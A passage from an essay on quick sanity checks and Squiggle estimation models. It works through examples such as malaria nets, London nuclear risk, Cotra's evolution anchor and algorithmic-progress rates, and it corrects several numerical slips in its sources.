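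Sempere's model can account for this argument, because a stronger movement would make success more likely, faster or cheaper, and all three are inputs. But their combined effect would have to improve by a factor of 73 for the midpoint to match nets. Attracting other funders helps less than it seems to, because the $2 billion to $20 billion is the cost of the whole campaign, whoever pays, and those funders might have done some good elsewhere with the money. The objection amounts to a claim that Sempere's guesses about politics were too pessimistic, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle that.

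### Is Squiggle worth learning?

In *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle* (2022), Sempere hoped that Squiggle would lead to better decisions. When a reader asked him to demonstrate this, he replied that people can definitely get value from simple estimates, but that whether Squiggle itself helps was "still to be seen". Another reader rebuilt one of the examples in ordinary JavaScript in about five minutes and doubted that a new syntax was worth learning. That reader then spent most of a day trying to draw a good interactive chart of the result, and decided that charts were the real advantage of such a tool.

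One of Sempere's examples does show a case where midpoints mislead. He estimated the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on London by multiplying three ranges:

- a direct confrontation between NATO and Russia: 0.5% to 5%
- nuclear weapons then being used in Europe: 1% to 20%
- London then being hit: 5% to 30%

The midpoints multiply to about 0.009% a year, but Sempere used the mean, which is about 0.02%. For someone with 40 to 60 years left to live, a month in London shortens life by an expected 3 hours using the first figure and 7 using the second. The mean is the right figure for this decision because much of the danger comes from the chance that the true probabilities are near the top of their ranges. If that person would give up five hours of life to stay, staying would be worthwhile under the first figure but not the second.

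A quick check and a detailed model will sometimes disagree. In advice he wrote after mentoring someone in forecasting, Ben Cottier suggests first looking for a mistake in the calculations, then seeing whether the two intervals overlap. If they do, there may be no conflict. If there is a conflict, he would ask other people about it, look for a fixable flaw in the model, and if that fails, try a different model. As a last resort, he would adjust the estimate by a fudge factor or average it with the check, and in either case publish both original numbers.

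Sempere's covid estimates from his summer class support that order. The two ranges overlapped, so the process would have ended at Cottier's second step. The original estimate had a midpoint of about 480,000 infections, and the check had one of about 140,000. Taking their geometric average would have given 260,000, which is further from the official 1.3 million than the original midpoint was.

### Estimates written by language models

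Gooen (2025), in *Introducing Squiggle AI*, reports that even skilled people often struggle with the programming and make errors in their models. To help, the institute released a tool in January 2025 that turns a question in plain English into a Squiggle model. A language model writes a first draft, fixes it until it runs, looks for suspicious results and adds explanations. A run took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes and cost 10 to 35 cents.

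Gooen found that building a model with the tool took 10 to 30 minutes instead of 2 to 3 hours. He had no measurements of its accuracy, and warned that it was overconfident, missed important considerations and often gave very different results when run again. He recommended generating two to four models for each question, and thought the tool was best for quick sanity checks and first drafts.

One of his examples compares restoring Notre-Dame with buying malaria nets. For $1 billion, the tool estimated 9,000 QALYs from the cathedral and 8 million from nets. The result for nets is $125 per QALY, which is inside Sempere's range. The gap between the two options is almost 900 times, so the tool could be badly wrong about either one without changing the answer. Another example put the social benefit of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which Gooen called clearly overconfident. The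 tool then ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much stronger models existed by late 2026, so these faults may no longer be typical.

The institute has since begun working on checking as well as writing. Gooen's *Announcing RoastMyPost* (December 2025) introduced a tool that uses language models to look for errors in blog posts, including errors in factual claims, forecasts and arithmetic. It can also do a basic review of Squiggle models. One user reported that it found two real problems in a post but kept flagging claims in the introduction as unsupported leaps, apparently because it had not processed the second half of the post, which supported them.

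According to the announcement, the mathematics check is limited mainly to simple arithmetic. It could catch a wrong division, but it would probably have missed the mistake in the criminal justice model, where Squiggle calculated the $76,000 correctly but that was the wrong average to use.

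## How do quick checks fare on claims about AI risk?

*Estimation for sanity checks* contains no examples about AI. But Sempere and his readers have applied the same kind of reasoning to AI elsewhere, most fully in an argument about a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made and weighted six estimates of the computation this would take, each based on a comparison with biology. One of these, the evolution anchor, assumes that training would take as much computation as all animal brains performed while humans were evolving. It serves as a rough upper bound, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10%.

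### Brains without a world

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her working, which is a Fermi estimate with three factors:

- time since the first neurons: about 10¹⁶ seconds
- animals alive at any moment: about 10²¹, mostly tiny ones such as nematode worms
- computation per animal: about 10⁴ operations a second

The product is 10⁴¹ operations. The first factor is slightly low, since Cotra's starting figure of 600 million years is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here.

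Sempere objected that this estimate includes the animals' brains but not their environment. A neuron's behaviour depends on what the animal senses, so anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate the surroundings too, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. He didn't know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. As a low reference point, he used the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second. At the high end, he considered a whole planet with a complex atmosphere, which he thought might require vastly more computing power than current supercomputers have. He cited one built for weather simulation that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

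The relevant threshold is the computation Cotra's animals perform, not what current supercomputers can do. The animals already perform 10²⁵ operations a second, about 170 million times as many as the weather machine, so simulating the environment changes her total only if it also takes something like 10²⁵ operations a second. But a finer weather model could close that gap. Halving the width of every cell produces eight times as many cells and requires about twice as many time steps, so the computation increases sixteenfold. Making the cells about 110 times narrower would use up the whole factor of 170 million. Cells that started 10 kilometres wide would then be about 90 metres wide, still far too coarse to simulate an animal's surroundings.

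A commenter on the EA Forum tried a different design. If the brains need 10²⁵ operations a second, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would barely change the total. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so that allows about 10¹⁰ operations a second per square metre, or 10¹² for each 10-metre square. This is roughly one high-end graphics card per square, which the commenter thought was probably enough. It is also about twice Minecraft's requirement, according to Sempere's source.

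The answer changes if each animal needs its own share of computing power. With 10²¹ worms, every 10-metre square contains 200 million of them, all sharing one graphics card. Giving each worm a modest card that runs 10¹¹ operations a second would take 10³² operations a second in total, seven orders of magnitude more than the brains. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered much and preferred to allow one card per human-sized creature. But worms supply most of the computation in Cotra's estimate. If worms matter so little that their surroundings can be left out, it isn't obvious why their neurons should count in full.

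Sempere called the reply a good starting point but doubted the division into squares. Animals and objects move from one square to the next, so the computers would have to coordinate at every boundary. The commenter had also suggested concentrating computing power wherever the creatures were, but Sempere worried this would make it hard to keep the world consistent. When the commenter answered that a thought experiment can take any amount of time to run, Sempere pointed out that the amount of computation then can't be used to predict a date, because having enough computers wouldn't mean anyone could use them this way.

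Cotra had considered the issue in her report. She wrote that game-playing programs used roughly as much computation as the games they played, and that supplying text or images took almost none. She thought the model would probably still use more computation than its environment, even in a rich simulated world.

Sempere and the commenter ended up closer than they began. The commenter had treated the anchor as a loose upper bound and hadn't realised that some people gave it much more weight. The commenter agreed that, for those people, the environment might add a few orders of magnitude and delay the forecast by decades or even centuries. Sempere had found the anchor persuasive because he accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. Even so, he suggested that most readers change their views by only 0.1% to 10%.

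### A check from sunlight

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt explain that they tried to estimate the missing compute during a 2023 mentorship programme but gave up after about 20 hours. They couldn't tell how much more compute a simulation needs as more things in it interact. They could have estimated the smallest world able to produce intelligence, but that would have defeated the anchor's purpose by replacing what evolution did with a guess about what might have been enough.

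They did collect other people's attempts. The table combines their figures with the commenter's, all over 10¹⁶ seconds.

| What the computers simulate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Minecraft, on one computer | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| The atmosphere, on one older supercomputer | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Surroundings, with one graphics card per 10-metre square | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Brains only (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Surroundings, with one graphics card per worm | 10⁴⁸ |
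| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

The last figure comes from a blogger who allowed one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider far too few. The estimates span 32 orders of magnitude, and nearly all of that range comes from disagreement about what to simulate, which more careful arithmetic can't resolve.

Ahuja and Schmidt then tried to use energy to set an upper limit on the computation, following an approach by Ege Erdil. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Erdil started from the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit, made large allowances for waste, and got 10⁴⁵ operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt instead calculated how much computation the same energy would support at the efficiency of a human body or brain. They report upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ for the body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ for the brain, both slightly below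 Cotra's figure.

These bounds fail a sanity check. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Cotra estimates that it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Over a billion years the Earth takes in 4 × 10³³ joules, so the bound should be about 2 × 10⁴⁷ operations, over three million times the published figure. Either the model behind that figure applies further reductions or one of its steps is wrong. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ is far below the larger bound, but that bound is too loose to be much of a test.

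Even a correct energy limit wouldn't answer Sempere. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the energy that sustained life on Earth might not be enough to simulate it.

### How the forecast turned out

In her report, Cotra estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Nobody can score those probabilities yet, but Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to 2040.

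Alexander mainly blames one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "effective compute" for this gain in efficiency multiplied by the computation used. If better methods halve the computation required, the same computers can do the work of twice as many.

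Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, but in the data Alexander uses, it improved by a factor of 3. Computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, closer to the 2.8 her forecast implied. Together, these rates mean that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

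In a simplified case, suppose transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest models had in 2020, and effective compute grows at a constant rate.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only computation corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
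| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's actual model was more elaborate and gave a later median, but the pattern is similar. When John Crox put newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, its estimate moved to 2030.

Alexander's retrospective also contains a slip that a quick check would catch. It gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations instead of 10⁴¹, which is ten thousand times too high. This doesn't affect his argument, because the anchor had little influence on the forecast. The error in Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress mattered more, but a checker who looked only for the largest error would have picked the anchor instead, because the rate was too low by a factor of only 2.3. That error compounds every year, and after eleven years it also amounts to a factor of ten thousand.

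### Could a quick check have caught it?

Comparing the rate with the evidence available in 2020 would have helped only a little. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. An older survey of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, or 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. Cotra chose a rate at the bottom of that range because she thought researchers would make slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Using 1.7 instead would have lowered the result of the simplified calculation from 22 years to 18, still well above the corrected 12.

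Recent estimates are higher, but they don't all measure the same thing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in size. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

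The uncertainty runs from 1 to 50 times a year, largely because k is in the exponent and differs between the three families. Cotra's 1.3 is inside that range, so this study alone doesn't prove her wrong. Other estimates are also higher than hers, which strengthens the case against her rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three of roughly 3 to 4 times a year.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the improvement at 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate includes post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, whereas the older estimate of 3 times a year covers only that first stage. It also follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least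 computation, rather than the most capable models. Cotra was instead estimating how fast the computation needed to train a transformative model was falling, which nobody could measure directly because no such model had been built.

No one could have looked up the right answer in 2020, but anyone could have tried a rate of 3 in a few minutes and seen that it removed nine years from the simplified calculation. Cotra came close to doing this, since she let readers change her inputs and said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed how little evidence supported this input. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, later criticised the model for using single values where it needed ranges. A Squiggle model with a wide range for the rate would have shown much more uncertainty about the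 date, even if its midpoint were wrong.

A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* had a different explanation from Alexander's, and thought the forecast was too late mainly because it left out AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's model added that effect and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander replies in his retrospective that this acceleration had barely begun by early 2026, so it can't explain why effective compute had already grown so much faster than Cotra expected. Alexander's explanation fits the record up to 2025 better, though the omission could still matter a great deal for later years.

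One of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had shaped the conclusion, and that if the rate of algorithmic progress had been higher, Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander answered that she had little room to adjust because she had only one suitable study to draw on. The reader replied that there was room, since Cotra's 2022 update had shortened her forecast through several other changes. Neither could show what would have happened, and redoing the arithmetic wouldn't help, because a model's arithmetic can be correct even if its inputs were chosen to reach a conclusion.

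### A risk curve with two numbers in it

A smaller example comes from Sempere's own 2022 post on more advanced uses of Squiggle. He wrote a function for the probability that advanced power-seeking AI exists by a given year, and multiplied it by the probability of an existential catastrophe if it does. The text gives the probability of catastrophe as 95%, but the code uses 0.5.

The first probability is zero for three years. After that, for t years from 2022, it is

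0.6 × (2 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.02 × (t − 3))) − 1)

The curve rises slowly towards a ceiling of 60%. In 2100, after 78 years, the exponent is −1.5 and the probability of such AI is 38%. Multiplying that probability by 0.95 gives a 36% risk of catastrophe, and multiplying it by 0.5 instead gives 19%.

| By | Power-seeking AI exists | Catastrophe, using the text's 95% | Catastrophe, using the code's 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
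| 2030 | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2050 | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| 2100 | 38% | 36% | 19% |

Anyone who compares the text with the code can find the mismatch in a minute. Readers can't tell from the arithmetic which number Sempere meant, because both are possible probabilities. The error would have been obvious if the code had used 9.5, because the risk in 2100 would have been 362%.

The mistake may not matter to someone deciding whether the risk deserves any attention, since 19% and 36% are both very high for a catastrophe of this kind. It matters more to someone choosing between work on AI and another cause that looks about equally good, because a factor of two could change their choice.

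The other inputs are harder to check. The ceiling implies a 40% chance that power-seeking AI never arrives, and the slope puts the chance of it existing by 2030 at only 3%. Sempere offered the curve mainly to demonstrate Squiggle and gave no evidence for either number. He acknowledged that the conditional risk shouldn't stay constant, because people would be much less prepared for such AI tomorrow than in 70 years. Making it fall over time would be easy in Squiggle, but he would still have to guess how fast.
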